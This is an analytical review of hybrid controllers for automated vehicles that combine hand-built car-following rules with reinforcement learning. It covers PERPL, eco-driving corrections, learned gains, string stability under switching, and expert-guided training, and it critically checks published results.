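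Long and colleagues compared PERPL with the linear rule alone and with a similar PPO network without the linear rule. They used a training set, a test set and an extreme set, each containing 100 leader trajectories of 50 seconds. The training and test trajectories came from ordinary motorway recordings, and the extreme set used the artificially harsh ones. The error in the table is the root mean square difference between the actual time gap and the 2-second target, averaged over trajectories.

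| Controller | Error, training set | Error, test set | Error, extreme set | Barrier active, extreme set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear rule | 0.326 s | 0.372 s | 1.726 s | 0% |
| PPO | 0.169 s | 0.172 s | 2.429 s | 7.92% |
| PERPL | 0.098 s | 0.149 s | 0.419 s | 0% |

The barrier was never active in the training or test sets. On the test set, PERPL's error is 60 per cent below the linear rule's but only 13 per cent below PPO's. PERPL's error also rises by half from the training set to the test set, while PPO's hardly changes. PERPL's advantage is largest on the extreme set, where its error is about a sixth of PPO's and a quarter of the linear rule's.

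PERPL also had a lower training loss than PPO over the first 3,000 rounds, and it handled changes in the leader trajectories much better. Its policy started out linear and gradually became nonlinear. When the training trajectories changed, its response shifted slightly where the gap error and the speed difference had opposite signs, for example when the car was too close but the leader was pulling away. The two terms of the linear rule oppose each other in those states. The policy stayed largely the same where the signs matched.

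### Checking the figures

The extreme-set results are inconsistent with the barrier as Long and colleagues describe it. If the barrier keeps every time gap between 1 and 3 seconds, the root mean square error from the 2-second target cannot exceed 1 second. The linear rule's average error was 1.726 seconds, so it left the permitted range in at least one run, yet the reported activation rate is zero. PPO's error of 2.429 seconds is also impossible if the barrier enforced both limits.

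The figures would be consistent if the barrier enforced only the lower limit, but this is a guess, because the paper says that it uses both limits. Errors above 1 second would then have to come from cars that had fallen too far behind. Such large errors arise easily at low speed, because the error formula divides the distance by the follower's own speed. A car that is 5 metres too far back has an error of 0.25 seconds at 20 m/s but 5 seconds at 1 m/s. The linear rule's 1.726 seconds might therefore reflect cars crawling along too far back, which wastes road space but is not dangerous.

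The only published example of the barrier intervening, in which it braked the PPO car at 12.1 m/s², also raises doubts. Because the barrier checks only one step ahead, it had a tenth of a second to correct an error that had built up slowly. A real car would have stayed below the one-second limit for longer. The example is also hard to match to the data, since it runs to the 170-second mark and the trajectories last only 50 seconds.

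Long and colleagues do not report repeated training runs or any spread between them. Silver and colleagues used five random seeds, and Johannink and colleagues used ten in simulation. The sixfold difference in the extreme set is unlikely to be due to chance in a single run, but the difference between 0.149 and 0.172 seconds on the test set could be. Long and colleagues also give no formula for the reward, so it is unclear how directly either learner was trained to reduce the error in the table.

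The linear rule may be an unnecessarily weak baseline. The radio delay makes it follow 0.3 seconds further back than intended at any steady speed, and this counts as error because the error formula, as printed, uses the leader's true position. A constant 0.3-second offset would account for most of the 0.326-second error on the training set. Without it, the error would be roughly 0.13 seconds on the training set, below PPO's 0.169, and about 0.22 seconds on the test set, still above both learned controllers. Setting the time gap in the formula to 1.7 seconds would remove the offset and still satisfy the low-frequency string condition. Long and colleagues did not test such a controller, so their results do not show how much of PERPL's improvement over the linear rule required learning.

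### Braking harder than necessary

Long and colleagues compare the policies in an example where the car travels at 15 m/s behind a leader at 10 m/s. PPO brakes at 2.1 m/s², the linear rule at about 4 m/s² and PERPL at 5.3 m/s². They take the harder braking as evidence that PERPL responds better in critical situations.

The size of the correction is unclear because the paper gives the gap error as 5 metres, but its actual gap of 27 metres and desired gap of 30 metres imply an error of 3. With an error of 3 metres, the published gains produce 3.7 m/s² of braking, so the network would have added 1.6 m/s². With an error of 5 metres, they produce 4.95 m/s², so the network would have added only 0.35 m/s². The 5-metre error seems more likely, since the paper plots each policy for gap errors of up to 5 metres and speed differences of up to 5 m/s, and that error would put this case at a corner of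 the plot.

PPO's response is not dangerous in this situation either. If the leader holds its speed and the follower keeps braking at 2.1 m/s², the follower matches the leader's speed after 2.4 seconds, and the gap shrinks by about 6 metres, to 21 metres. PERPL brakes at 5.3 m/s², which preserves more distance but exceeds the 3.9 m/s² that Long and colleagues use as a comfortable deceleration for human drivers. Hard braking also gives the vehicle behind less time to react. The run in which PPO drifted too close for forty seconds is better evidence of a fault in its policy.

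### PERPL in mixed traffic

For the mixed-traffic test, Long and colleagues simulated a line of ten vehicles. The first followed a trajectory recorded on a Californian motorway during frequent stop-and-go traffic. Three of the others were automated, and IDM drivers controlled the remaining six. The comfort score is a weighted measure of squared acceleration, and lower values are better in every column.

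| Controller of the automated vehicles | Time-gap error | Damping ratio | Comfort score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear rule | 0.439 s | 0.616 | 0.301 |
| PPO | 0.233 s | 0.575 | 0.263 |
| PERPL | 0.204 s | 0.558 | 0.249 |

PERPL does best on all three measures, but it beats PPO by only 12 per cent on time-gap error, 3 per cent on damping ratio and 5 per cent on comfort. Compared with the linear rule, PPO alone achieves nearly nine tenths of PERPL's reduction in time-gap error and about seven tenths of its improvement in damping. In this ordinary but congested traffic, most of the benefit seems to come from learning rather than from the linear rule built into PERPL. Without repeated runs, it is uncertain which of the two learned controllers is better.

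Long and colleagues also simulated 40 following vehicles and varied the share controlled by PERPL from 0 to 100 per cent. Speed fluctuations decreased as that share grew. They did not repeat the test with the linear rule or PPO alone, so it does not show that the combination caused the decrease.

The closest related work, *Hybrid car following control for CAVs* (Yue, Shi and colleagues, 2024), also combines linear feedback with deep reinforcement learning to damp traffic oscillations. It is not fully independent, because two of the four researchers also worked on PERPL.

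### One policy for many intersections

Jayawardana, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Generalizing Cooperative Eco-driving via Multi-residual Task Learning*, tested whether a learned correction can help one policy handle many different roads. They studied eco-driving, in which automated vehicles approach traffic lights in a way that reduces emissions from all traffic, including the human-driven vehicles behind them. They generated nearly 600 artificial approaches to intersections, which differed in lane length, number of lanes, traffic volume, speed limit and signal timing. They simulated each approach once with 20 per cent automated vehicles and once with 100 per cent, giving about 1,200 scenarios.

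Their hand-built controller follows three rules. If the car will reach the light during the green phase at its present speed, it keeps that speed. If it will arrive too early, it slows down to arrive just as the light turns green. For example, a car 200 metres from a light that turns green in 25 seconds would aim for 8 m/s. In all other cases, the car drives like an IDM driver. The first two rules ignore all other vehicles, so the car might approach the light at the right speed and still have to stop behind a queue.

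A single PPO network then learned a correction for all the scenarios. Its inputs included nearby vehicles and features of the intersection, such as lane length and signal phases. Jayawardana and colleagues initialized the last layer to zero and trained the critic for 30 iterations in advance. For comparison, they trained a network from scratch on the same scenarios. The table gives changes relative to traffic with only IDM drivers.

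| Controller | Automated share | Emissions | Speed | Throughput |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO from scratch | 20% | +64.1% | −27.7% | −34.7% |
| Hand-built rules | 20% | +13.1% | −21.1% | −30.1% |
| Rules plus correction | 20% | −14.0% | +12.4% | +8.0% |
| PPO from scratch | 100% | +95.9% | −30.9% | −68.1% |
| Hand-built rules | 100% | −25.1% | +11.7% | −3.9% |
| Rules plus correction | 100% | −29.1% | +17.1% | +5.7% |

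When every vehicle is automated, the rules alone achieve most of the emission reduction, and the correction adds 4 percentage points. When only 20 per cent of vehicles are automated, the rules alone increase emissions, and the correction turns the increase into a reduction, a difference of 27 percentage points. The correction therefore contributes most where the rules' assumption of an empty road is wrong.

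The network trained from scratch is a weak comparison because it performed much worse than ordinary driving. Jayawardana and colleagues attribute this to vehicles following one another, which lets one badly driven vehicle spoil the training of others. When they added random noise to the vehicles' accelerations, performance fell by 18 per cent with the rules alone and by 3 per cent with the correction.

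The paper describes the result as better generalisation but does not report keeping any intersections out of training. The experiment shows that one network can learn useful corrections for many intersections it was trained on, but not how the policy would perform at new ones.

The advantage shrank in more realistic scenarios. *Multi-residual Mixture of Experts Learning for Cooperative Control in Multi-vehicle Systems* (Jayawardana, Li and colleagues, 2025) used data from 2,573 intersections in three American metropolitan areas. The hand-built controller was GLOSA, the industry-standard method that had inspired the earlier rules. The figures below are reductions in emissions relative to IDM drivers, so higher is better.

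| Area and automated share | GLOSA | GLOSA plus correction | Mixture plus correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas–Fort Worth, 30% | 0.75% | 1.93% | 5.90% |
| Dallas–Fort Worth, 100% | 1.31% | 1.26% | 9.98% |
| Atlanta, 30% | 1.58% | 1.36% | 6.43% |
| Atlanta, 100% | 3.71% | 2.58% | 14.40% |
| Salt Lake City, 30% | 1.02% | 1.39% | 6.31% |
| Salt Lake City, 100% | 1.49% | 1.50% | 10.32% |

GLOSA with a learned correction reduced emissions less than GLOSA alone in three of the six cases, so starting the correction at zero did not prevent training from making the controller worse on this measure. The correction improved throughput in all six cases. The reward included speed as well as emissions, so training may have increased speed by giving up some of the reduction in emissions.

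The last column comes from a policy that can switch between five simple controllers and adds a learned correction to whichever it selects. The options are GLOSA, the IDM, a slight constant acceleration, a slight constant deceleration and no action. Selecting no action lets the network determine the whole acceleration where none of the other options is useful. Early in training, the policy mostly selected constant acceleration, which at least kept the car moving. Later, it selected constant deceleration and no action more often. This policy reduced emissions by 4 to 9 percentage points more than the best alternative in each case. Even a crude starting controller can thus be useful for part of the task, and corrections can work poorly when added to a sophisticated controller in traffic it does not model.

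## Letting the learner set the controller's parameters

The learner can also work inside the hand-built formula. The network then outputs the controller's parameters, such as its gains or its desired time gap, and the formula computes the acceleration from them. For a linear rule with three gains, this gives

u = K_d(x)·(s − d₀ − h·v) + K_v(x)·(v_L − v) + K_a(x)·a_L

where a_L is the leader's acceleration and x is the state that the network reads. Because x changes as the car drives, so do the gains.

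### What the formula still determines

If the gap error, the speed difference and the leader's acceleration are all zero, the commanded acceleration is zero whatever the gains. Changing the gains therefore cannot disturb a car that is already following perfectly, though an added correction can. If the gains are never negative, the formula also fixes the direction of the response whenever its three terms have the same sign, so a car that is too close to a braking leader and closing in on it cannot accelerate.

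When the terms have opposite signs, the network has much more freedom. Suppose the car is 8 metres too far back and closing at 5 m/s on a leader travelling at constant speed. With gains between 0 and 2, the formula can produce any acceleration from −10 to +16 m/s².

New gains cannot correct every fault. They cannot remove the 4.5-metre offset that radio delay caused in the simulations of Long and colleagues, because the measured gap is wrong and, at constant speed, any positive gap gain drives the error in that measured gap to zero. They also cannot make the car brake early for a queue further ahead while the vehicle directly in front still drives steadily, even if the network receives data about the queue.

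An added correction of zero leaves the hand-built controller intact, but if the network sets the gains directly, an output of zero stops the car from responding to its leader. To start training from calibrated gains, the designer has to make the network output changes to those gains instead.

### Three learned gains

Yi and colleagues use a TD3 network to choose all three gains at every step. Their formula has a time gap of 1.1 seconds and a standstill distance of 2 metres, and the leader's acceleration arrives 0.2 seconds late. A search checks each set of gains against the string-stability condition and replaces any set that fails. The reward does not include string stability.

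Suppose the network outputs 0.3 for K_d, 0.4 for K_v and 0.2 for K_a. The condition for slow waves is K_d·h² + 2·K_v·h + 2·K_a ≥ 2, but with these gains the left side is only 1.64. The search examines a small box of values around these gains and widens it until it finds a set that meets the condition, such as 0.37, 0.47 and 0.27, which give 2.02. Keeping the change small preserves most of what the network has learned.

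Yi and colleagues took 1,286 pairs of vehicles from the Next Generation Simulation (NGSIM) recordings, made on one afternoon in 2005 on the I-80 motorway near San Francisco, and used 900 pairs for training and 386 for testing. In each run, the recorded leader drove as it had on the road, and the simulated car replaced the recorded follower.

They compared the method with TD3 and its predecessor, deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), which both output the acceleration directly and learned from the same reward. A third baseline was cooperative adaptive cruise control (CACC), a hand-built rule with fixed gains that also uses the leader's acceleration. Lower values are better in every column of the table, though the reward favours a time gap of 1.26 seconds. The risk score adds up how far and for how long the time to collision was below 3 seconds. Discomfort is the mean squared jerk, where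 jerk is the rate of change of acceleration.

| Controller | Risk | Discomfort | Mean time gap | Mean damping ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned gains | 0.32 | 0.31 | 1.41 s | 0.71 |
| TD3 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.39 s | 0.88 |
| DDPG | 0.60 | 0.54 | 1.39 s | 0.94 |
| CACC, fixed gains | 0.63 | 0.84 | 1.44 s | 1.01 |
| Recorded human drivers | 9.13 | 0.68 | 1.65 s | 1.04 |

The learned gains give the best results on every measure except the time gap, where they differ from TD3 by only 0.02 seconds. The improvements in comfort and damping are large. The learned gains also reach a higher reward than TD3 and DDPG, and reach it sooner, although Yi and colleagues do not report the spread between repeated training runs.

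The safety advantage over the other automated controllers is less certain because all of them were rarely in danger. The time to collision was below 3 seconds for 0.6 seconds with the learned gains and 1.2 seconds with CACC. If these are totals for the whole test, as the paper's risk calculation implies, the difference is 0.6 seconds in about 9,300 seconds of driving. Yi and colleagues convert the two times into probabilities that differ by a factor of ten, although the times themselves differ only by a factor of two.

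The choice of reward weights affects the risk score about as much as the choice of method. When Yi and colleagues gave comfort three times the weight of safety, the risk score of the learned gains rose to 0.46, the same as TD3's. Weighting safety heavily lowered it to 0.19. But the damping ratio stayed between 0.70 and 0.75 for every set of weights they tried, as one would expect if the formula and the search, rather than the reward, produce most of the damping.

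Comparison with CACC is a poor test of how much the learning adds. CACC's fixed gains failed the string-stability condition at every step, so it differs from the learned controller both because it cannot adapt and because its gains are unsuitable. Constant gains of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2 would satisfy the slow-wave condition without any learning. Yi and colleagues did not test a fixed controller that meets their condition, so some of the improvement in damping may come from better gains rather than from adapting them.

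### Short recordings and long waves

The damping ratio was below 1 in 98 per cent of test runs with the learned gains, compared with 79 per cent for TD3 and 48 per cent for the human drivers. Most of the exceptions with the learned gains began with a large gap, which the car accelerated to close. That acceleration raises the ratio even though the leader did not cause it.

A more serious limitation is that the test runs last only 24 seconds on average. *Understanding traffic flow evolution in mixed autonomy traffic* (2026) finds that at 10 m/s, current automated vehicles amplify only waves with periods above roughly 57 seconds, and that this threshold rises with speed. A 24-second recording covers less than half of such a wave, so any evidence about these waves has to come from the formula.

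Yi and colleagues also simulated ten of their cars behind a leader that at times braked at 7.6 m/s² and accelerated at 3 m/s². Each car had a lower root mean square acceleration than the one ahead, and the ratio between the two rose from 0.45 for the first car to 0.86 for the tenth. Multiplying these ratios gives the tenth car about 3 per cent of the leader's root mean square acceleration. All time gaps stayed above one second. In a line of 100 cars, the ratio levelled off at about 0.98.

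They attribute the weaker damping further back to the disturbance already being small, but with a linear rule the ratio does not depend on the size of the disturbance. A more likely explanation is that the first cars remove the quick oscillations and leave the slow ones, which a follower passes on almost unchanged because it must eventually match its leader's speed.

### What the search can let through

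Yi and colleagues report that their gains met the string-stability condition in 100 per cent of test steps. The search does not guarantee this. If it reaches its limit without finding acceptable gains, it returns the network's original ones with a message that it found no solution. The 100 per cent figure implies that this did not happen in the test, but it could in other traffic. Returning a fixed set of gains known to meet the condition would provide the guarantee.

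The range of permitted gains creates another problem. The argument behind the search assumes that no gain is negative, yet the permitted range is −2 to 2. Before division by K_d, the slow-wave condition reads

K_d·(K_d·h² + 2·K_v·h + 2·K_a − 2) ≥ 0

With K_d = −0.5 and the other two gains at zero, both factors are negative, so their product is positive and the gains pass. They also meet the remaining conditions. But if a car with these gains is travelling at its leader's speed and is 5 metres too close, it accelerates towards the leader at 2.5 m/s². The frequency test compares oscillations on the assumption that the car settles, which this car does not do.

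The reward penalises such driving, so training should teach the network to avoid it, and the low risk score suggests that it did. But Yi and colleagues do not publish the gains the network produced. Restricting K_d to positive values and the other two gains to non-negative values would rule out this case without relying on training.

### Gains that change while the car drives

Even a correct stability check applies only to gains that stay fixed. But the network replaces the gains at every step, and a car that is stable with either of two sets of gains can be unstable when it alternates between them.

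Take Yi and colleagues' time gap of 1.1 seconds, ignore the actuator lag, and consider two sets of gains:

- strong: K_d = 2, K_v = 0, K_a = 0
- weak: K_d = 0.1, K_v = 0, K_a = 0.95

Both sets of gains meet the string-stability condition, and with either set alone, a car behind a leader at constant speed returns to its desired gap. Suppose the car starts at the leader's speed but 1 metre too far back, and the controller applies the strong gains for 0.76 seconds and then the weak gains for 5.6 seconds. Under the strong gains the car accelerates until it is closing at 0.61 m/s. Under the weak gains it hardly brakes, so it overshoots and ends up 1.42 metres too close. After a second cycle, 12.7 seconds from the start, it is 2 metres too far back. If the switching continues, the deviation keeps doubling every 12.7 seconds, even though the leader's speed stays constant.

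The weak gains pass the string test mainly because of K_a, the gain on the leader's acceleration. Behind a leader at steady speed, the K_a term is zero, so it doesn't slow the approach. Alternating between the two sets of gains then builds up an oscillation, because one set adds speed in time with it and the other removes too little of that speed.

*Stability Criteria for Switched and Hybrid Systems*, by Shorten, Wirth and colleagues, reviews the mathematics of such cases. Control engineers meet the same problem in gain scheduling, where a controller changes its gains with operating conditions such as an aircraft's dynamic pressure. In *Guaranteed Properties of Gain Scheduled Control for Linear Parameter-varying Plants*, Shamma and Athans (1991) point out that a design can have excellent properties at every fixed setting and still lose all of them, including basic stability, once the settings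 vary.

A worked example from MathWorks, which makes Matlab, reproduces one of their cases. The system behaves much as it does with a fixed parameter when the parameter completes a cycle in about five minutes, but it is unstable when the cycle takes about three seconds.

Yi and colleagues' network is more constrained than this example suggests. Its only inputs are the gap error, the speed difference and the leader's acceleration, which are all zero in steady following. The gains therefore stay close to one fixed set when disturbances are small enough, provided that neither the network nor the search makes the gains jump when the inputs are near zero. If that set is locally stable and passes the test, the string-stability result holds to a first approximation. Larger disturbances, such as hard braking, move the inputs far from zero and can change the gains substantially, so "theoretical string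 stability" is too strong a description of the controller as a whole. The ten-car simulation is encouraging because it included hard braking and showed no amplification, but it covers only one leader trajectory.

### Restoring the guarantee

One remedy is to change the gains slowly. Shamma and Athans prove that a system that is stable at every fixed setting, with a uniform minimum rate of decay, remains stable if the settings vary slowly enough. If the gains change abruptly, the system can be kept stable by requiring a minimum time between switches, called the dwell time. In the two-set example, a dwell time of one minute would be enough, since even under the weak gains a deviation shrinks to about 4 per cent of its initial size in that time. But a network that can change its gains only once a minute cannot use them to respond when the vehicle ahead brakes.

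The other remedy allows changes at any speed but restricts the gains. It uses a Lyapunov function, a quantity similar to energy that is zero at the desired state, positive everywhere else and always falling as the system moves. If the same function falls under every permitted set of gains, no sequence of switches can make it rise. Shorten and colleagues give a simple test for whether two second-order systems share a quadratic function of this kind. For a car with positive K_d behind a steady leader, the test reduces to

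(h·K_d + K_v)·(h·K_d′ + K_v′) > (√K_d − √K_d′)²

where the primes mark the second set. The left side measures damping and the right side measures how much the gap gain changes. In the example the left side is 0.24 and the right side is 1.21, so the test fails. Raising K_v to 0.5 in both sets increases the left side to 1.65, and the car then settles however fast the gains alternate.

A network chooses from a continuous range of gains, not just two sets, so one function has to work for all of them. If the permitted gains form a box, a quadratic function that works at every corner works throughout the box, and standard software can find one. Confining the network to that box would then prove that a single car settles behind a steady leader. To prove string stability, the function must also limit how much of the leader's speed fluctuation the follower passes on. Yi and colleagues' search proves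 neither result, because it examines each set of gains separately.

### Learning the time gap

A network can keep the gains fixed and set the desired time gap. This is easier to interpret than adjusting the gains, since passengers and traffic engineers both understand a change from 1.5 to 2 seconds. String stability at fixed settings is also simple to check. A longer gap makes the linear rule's slow-wave condition easier to meet, so the designer need only check the shortest gap allowed.

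Changing the time gap, unlike changing the gains, moves the desired position, so the car reacts even if it was following perfectly. With the gap gain of 0.62 that Long and colleagues use, increasing the time gap by 0.1 seconds at 15 m/s makes the car brake at 0.93 m/s². A network that varies the time gap quickly can therefore start a wave even when the car ahead holds a steady speed. Preventing this requires limits on both the time gap and its rate of change.

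*Learning to Influence Vehicles' Routing in Mixed-Autonomy Networks* (2023), an early use of learned time gaps, trains a policy to reduce total travel time rather than to damp waves. The policy takes the density of traffic on each road as input and sets the time gap of the automated cars there. Shorter gaps raise a road's capacity and so influence which route drivers choose.

A car-following controller can respond to traffic beyond the vehicle directly ahead by adjusting its time gap. Iovine, Valentini and colleagues (2015) hand-designed a rule that adjusts the gap according to aggregate traffic quantities. They call this approach mesoscopic because it lies between describing individual cars (microscopic) and describing traffic as a flow (macroscopic). Mirabilio, Iovine and colleagues (2020), in *String Stability of a Vehicular Platoon with the use of Macroscopic Information*, later proved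 string stability for controllers of this type in a line of only automated vehicles.

*Mesoscopic-Informed Residual Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive CAV Headway Control in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic*, by Nozari, Kamal and colleagues, applies residual learning to a controller parameter, the time gap. Each automated car first computes a time gap from a measure of speeds further ahead, using a hand-written rule that keeps the result within limits. A SAC network shared by all the automated cars then adds a correction to this time gap, and a CACC formula computes the acceleration. The formula's feedforward and free-flow terms change along with the desired distance, so that its parts remain consistent.

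Nozari and colleagues simulated a ring road with IDM drivers and several shares of automated cars, which drove either in one block or spread among the human drivers. Their method reduced fluctuations in speed and time gap and damped disturbances from the front of the line to the rear more strongly than three alternatives: CACC with a fixed time gap, the hand-written rule without learning, and a learned correction trained with PPO. The comparison with the hand-written rule is the most useful because that controller has the same traffic information and lacks only the learned correction. The method's advantage over it suggests that learning contributed something beyond the extra data. However, a ring road is a favourable setting because no cars enter, leave or change lane, and a wave keeps returning to the same cars.

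A time gap can also vary without any learning. *Transient-Safe Platooning via Dynamic Headway* (2026) adds a quadratic speed-dependent term to the usual desired gap when vehicles join a platoon. The term comes from a worst-case analysis with limited braking and acceleration, and it disappears as the speeds converge. If conditions are ideal and no vehicle reverses, changing only the first follower's control law guarantees the safety of the whole platoon. The proof covers the time gap as it changes, which a check at each fixed value does not, but it does not yet cover non-ideal conditions.

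For the automated vehicles now on the road, the time gap may be less useful to adjust than the controller's gains. *Understanding traffic flow evolution in mixed autonomy traffic* finds that these vehicles already keep longer time gaps at low speeds, where they also amplify disturbances most. Lengthening those gaps further would reduce capacity without necessarily stopping the amplification. Adjusting the gains could improve how the vehicles respond to the leader's speed changes, which could reduce the amplification without reducing capacity.

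## Using the expert during training and then letting go

In the designs so far, the hand-built formula still helps compute the acceleration in the finished car. A designer can also use the controller only during training, where the literature usually calls it the expert, and deploy the network alone. The expert can then rely on sensors or computing time that the finished car lacks. But the deployed car has no formula to analyse, and unless the designer adds a separate fallback, it keeps only as much of the expert's caution as the network has learned.

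### Imitation first, reinforcement learning second

Wang, Wu and Ci (2026), in *Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control with Model-Based Imitation Reinforcement Learning in Mixed Traffic*, use MPC as the expert. A network first learns to reproduce the MPC's decisions (imitation learning), then becomes the actor in SAC, which continues to train it by reinforcement learning. In simulated mixed traffic, the method improved convergence, and the finished controller had a higher reward, lower tracking error and better platoon stability than the baseline. Because training continues after imitation, the method also avoids the limitation raised by Long and colleagues, that a network which only imitates an MPC cannot outperform it.

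The expert determines where SAC starts, and SAC can move away from that starting point from the first update. The expert's influence has no weight to tune. The MPC's limits on speed, braking and gap do not carry over as constraints, because the network has only seen examples of decisions that respected them.

Performance can drop as soon as the second stage begins. SAC adjusts the actor to increase

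Q(s, a) − α·log π(a|s)

where Q(s, a) is the critic's estimate of the return after action a in state s, and the second term is the bonus for randomness, with weight α. As in residual learning, the danger comes from the untrained critic. Suppose the actor has learned to brake at 3.7 m/s² behind a slower leader, and the critic happens to rate gentler braking higher. The update then makes the car brake less. The critic can correct its estimate only after the car has driven that way and collected poor rewards, and by then the actor may have changed in many other states too.

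The evidence for this comes from simulated robots rather than cars. Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Online RL Fine Tuning with Offline Pre-trained Policy Only*, found that a randomly initialised critic made the actor forget a good policy. Like Silver and colleagues, they start with a warm-up that trains only the critic. During the warm-up, the frozen actor occasionally takes a random action. Without it, training failed completely on the hardest tasks, and a warm-up of 5,000 steps was still too short for the best results.

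Even with a warm-up, performance sometimes dipped when the pre-trained policy was weak. Adding an imitation term to the actor's objective removed the dip but could limit final performance. When Xiao and colleagues imitated only the latest 20,000 transitions, performance rose faster at first but collapsed later.

It is less clear whether the critic should also learn from the expert's recordings before the second stage. In *Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024), pre-training the critic as well as the actor prevented the decline that followed when only the actor was pre-trained. But in *Do You Really Need to Pretrain Q-Functions for Online RL Fine-Tuning?* (2026), Dong, Polonsky and colleagues found that pre-training the critic had little benefit on six robot-arm tasks, and sometimes did harm. They argue that such a critic learns the value of continuing to act like the pre-trained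 policy, while fine-tuning needs values for a better policy.

The algorithm that Dong and colleagues used helps reconcile the two results. It leaves the pre-trained policy intact and learns a bounded edit to that policy's actions, so a random critic can do only limited damage. An SAC actor has no such bound, so their result is a weak reason to skip the warm-up. *Critic-Free Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* (2026) takes an intermediate approach, starting with a new critic and training it briefly on recorded data.

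### A penalty for departing from a physics model

Training can penalize the learner for departing from the expert, instead of having it copy the expert beforehand. Fischer, Trofimov and Stiller apply this in *Physics-informed Reinforcement Learning for Automated Merging in Dense Traffic* to a car joining a main road where drivers want to go only 4 to 6 m/s. Some drivers yield and others do not, and the car has to infer which from their behaviour. The policy chooses a jerk of −1, 0 or +1 m/s³ once a second.

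The physics model is a version of the IDM that steers the car towards a gap between two vehicles:

a_phys = a_max·[1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s*_f / g(s_f))² + (s*_r / g(s_r))²]

Here s_f and s_r are the distances to the vehicles at the front and rear of the gap. The car should keep a distance s*_f from the front vehicle, and the rear vehicle should keep a distance s*_r from the car. The last term, which is not in the ordinary IDM, makes the car accelerate when the rear vehicle is too close. The function g smooths the distances and, with the published settings, never falls below about 6 metres. This minimum keeps the acceleration finite while the car is still alongside a vehicle it will later follow.

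Fischer and colleagues use a second network, rather than the formula, to choose the gap. They trained this network on the driving of a PPO policy that was given how cooperative each driver was, so their prior is partly learned.

The penalised objective, which training minimises, is

L = L_PPO + λ·L_phys

L_phys = average over states of ⅓·Σⱼ π(j)·(a + j·Δt − a_phys)²

where π(j) is the probability of jerk j, a is the car's present acceleration and Δt is one second. The bracket is the difference between the acceleration that jerk j would produce and the one the model recommends.

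Suppose a is zero and the model outputs a deceleration of 1 m/s². A jerk of −1 matches this, while a jerk of +1 misses by 2 m/s² and incurs a penalty of λ·4/3. Suppose also that PPO's estimate is 0.5 higher for +1 than for −1 because a gap is opening ahead. At λ = 0.2 the penalty is 0.27, so +1 still scores higher, but at λ = 2 it is 2.67 and −1 scores higher. Because the error is squared, even λ = 0.2 can outweigh PPO's estimates when the disagreement is large. If the model outputs a deceleration of 5 m/s², the penalties for the two jerks differ by 1.3, which exceeds the 0.5 advantage.

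Fischer and colleagues start λ at 0.2 and reduce it steadily to zero over the first 30 per cent of a million training steps. PPO alone optimises the policy for the remaining 700,000 steps. Training with the penalty converged faster, although the comparison leaves out the training of the policy that supplied data for the gap network.

Both learners trained in moderate traffic and were tested on 1,000 merges in each traffic condition. In moderate traffic, the success rates were 95.8 per cent with the penalty and 95.3 per cent without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. In denser traffic, which neither learner had seen in training, the rates were 94.5 per cent with the penalty and 86.4 per cent without it. If the penalty caused this gap, it must have done so by changing the solution that training reached, because the penalty itself had ended long before the tests.

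The penalty may not be the only cause, because Fischer and colleagues tuned the two learners separately and gave plain PPO a bonus for randomness eight times as large. They also do not report how much results varied between training runs. All the failures were collisions, so even the better policy crashed in about one in eighteen dense merges. No part of the driver model remains at deployment to prevent these crashes.

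*Control Regularization for Reduced Variance Reinforcement Learning* (2019) examines how heavily to weight the prior in car-following, using data from five cars on eight miles of public road. The learner controlled the fourth car, and the prior was a crude rule that kept it far from both neighbours. High weights held the learner too close to this inefficient rule. Intermediate weights gave the best learning, and the resulting controller outperformed both the rule and DDPG without a prior.

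A fading penalty can also fail altogether. *Bootstrapping Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Policies for Autonomous Driving* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) simulated a car that is boxed in by two slow vehicles and has to drop back before it can overtake. A hand-written rule succeeded every time, but SAC never did, with or without a penalty for departing from the rule. Without the penalty, adding recordings of the rule's driving to the training data, with a bonus for the recorded actions, raised success to 100 per cent but led to collisions in 5 per cent of tests. Using both the recordings and the penalty gave 100 per cent success without collisions, at an average speed of 12.6 m/s, compared with 11.5 m/s for the rule.

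Zhang and colleagues suggest that the penalty alone restricted exploration by tying the learner to the rule's actions, but a learner tied to those actions would have escaped, as the rule always did. The penalty more likely faded too soon. Its weight is 200 times SAC's weight on randomness, which standard tuning reduces whenever the policy is more random than a target value. Their target is −1, and the randomness of a choice among nine actions cannot fall below zero, so both weights keep shrinking. Their discount factor of 0.8, at two decisions a second, also leaves a reward ten seconds away with about 1 per cent of its value, so once the penalty is gone, the learner has little reason to slow down now to overtake later.

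Some designs keep the physics penalty in the reward permanently. *Physics-informed reinforcement learning for merging control in mixed traffic* does this and also masks actions that break safety rules. Merging success rose by up to 9.44 per cent compared with uncontrolled traffic. A permanent penalty changes which policy is optimal, while one that fades out affects only how the agent learns the optimal policy. The mask can protect the car on the road only if it stays active after training.

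### Expert advice when the learner is uncertain

A penalty applies in every state, including those the learner already handles well. *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Abouelazm, Klingebiel and colleagues, 2026) instead lets the expert take over only where the learner is uncertain. The car crosses junctions without traffic lights in the CARLA driving simulator. The network receives camera and laser-scanner data and chooses the acceleration, while a separate controller steers. The expert is CARLA's rule-based Traffic Manager, which has access to the exact state of every vehicle.

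The learner predicts a range of possible returns for each action instead of a single average, and makes several such predictions from different subsets of its data. Disagreement between the predictions can trigger advice, since it indicates too little experience of the situation. A wide spread among the worst predicted returns for the chosen action can also trigger advice, since it indicates risk that more training may not remove, such as that from a hidden vehicle. The threshold for each measurement is set at a percentile of its own recent values.

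After a trigger, the expert drives for a commitment period, because a single corrected step would show the learner too little of a manoeuvre. The learner must then drive alone for a cooldown period. Five steps of each worked best. The expert's driving goes into the same training data as the learner's and receives the ordinary reward, so the learner can discover that an expert action was poor.

Abouelazm and colleagues express the advice budget as a percentage of training, but they define it in one place as a limit on the number of requests and in another as the part of training in which advice is available. Only the second definition fits their results. With equal commitment and cooldown periods, the expert can never drive more than half the time, so budgets of 50 and 75 per cent would be equivalent under the first definition, yet they gave very different results. Under the second, a 50 per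 cent budget means that the expert drives for at most a quarter of all training steps.

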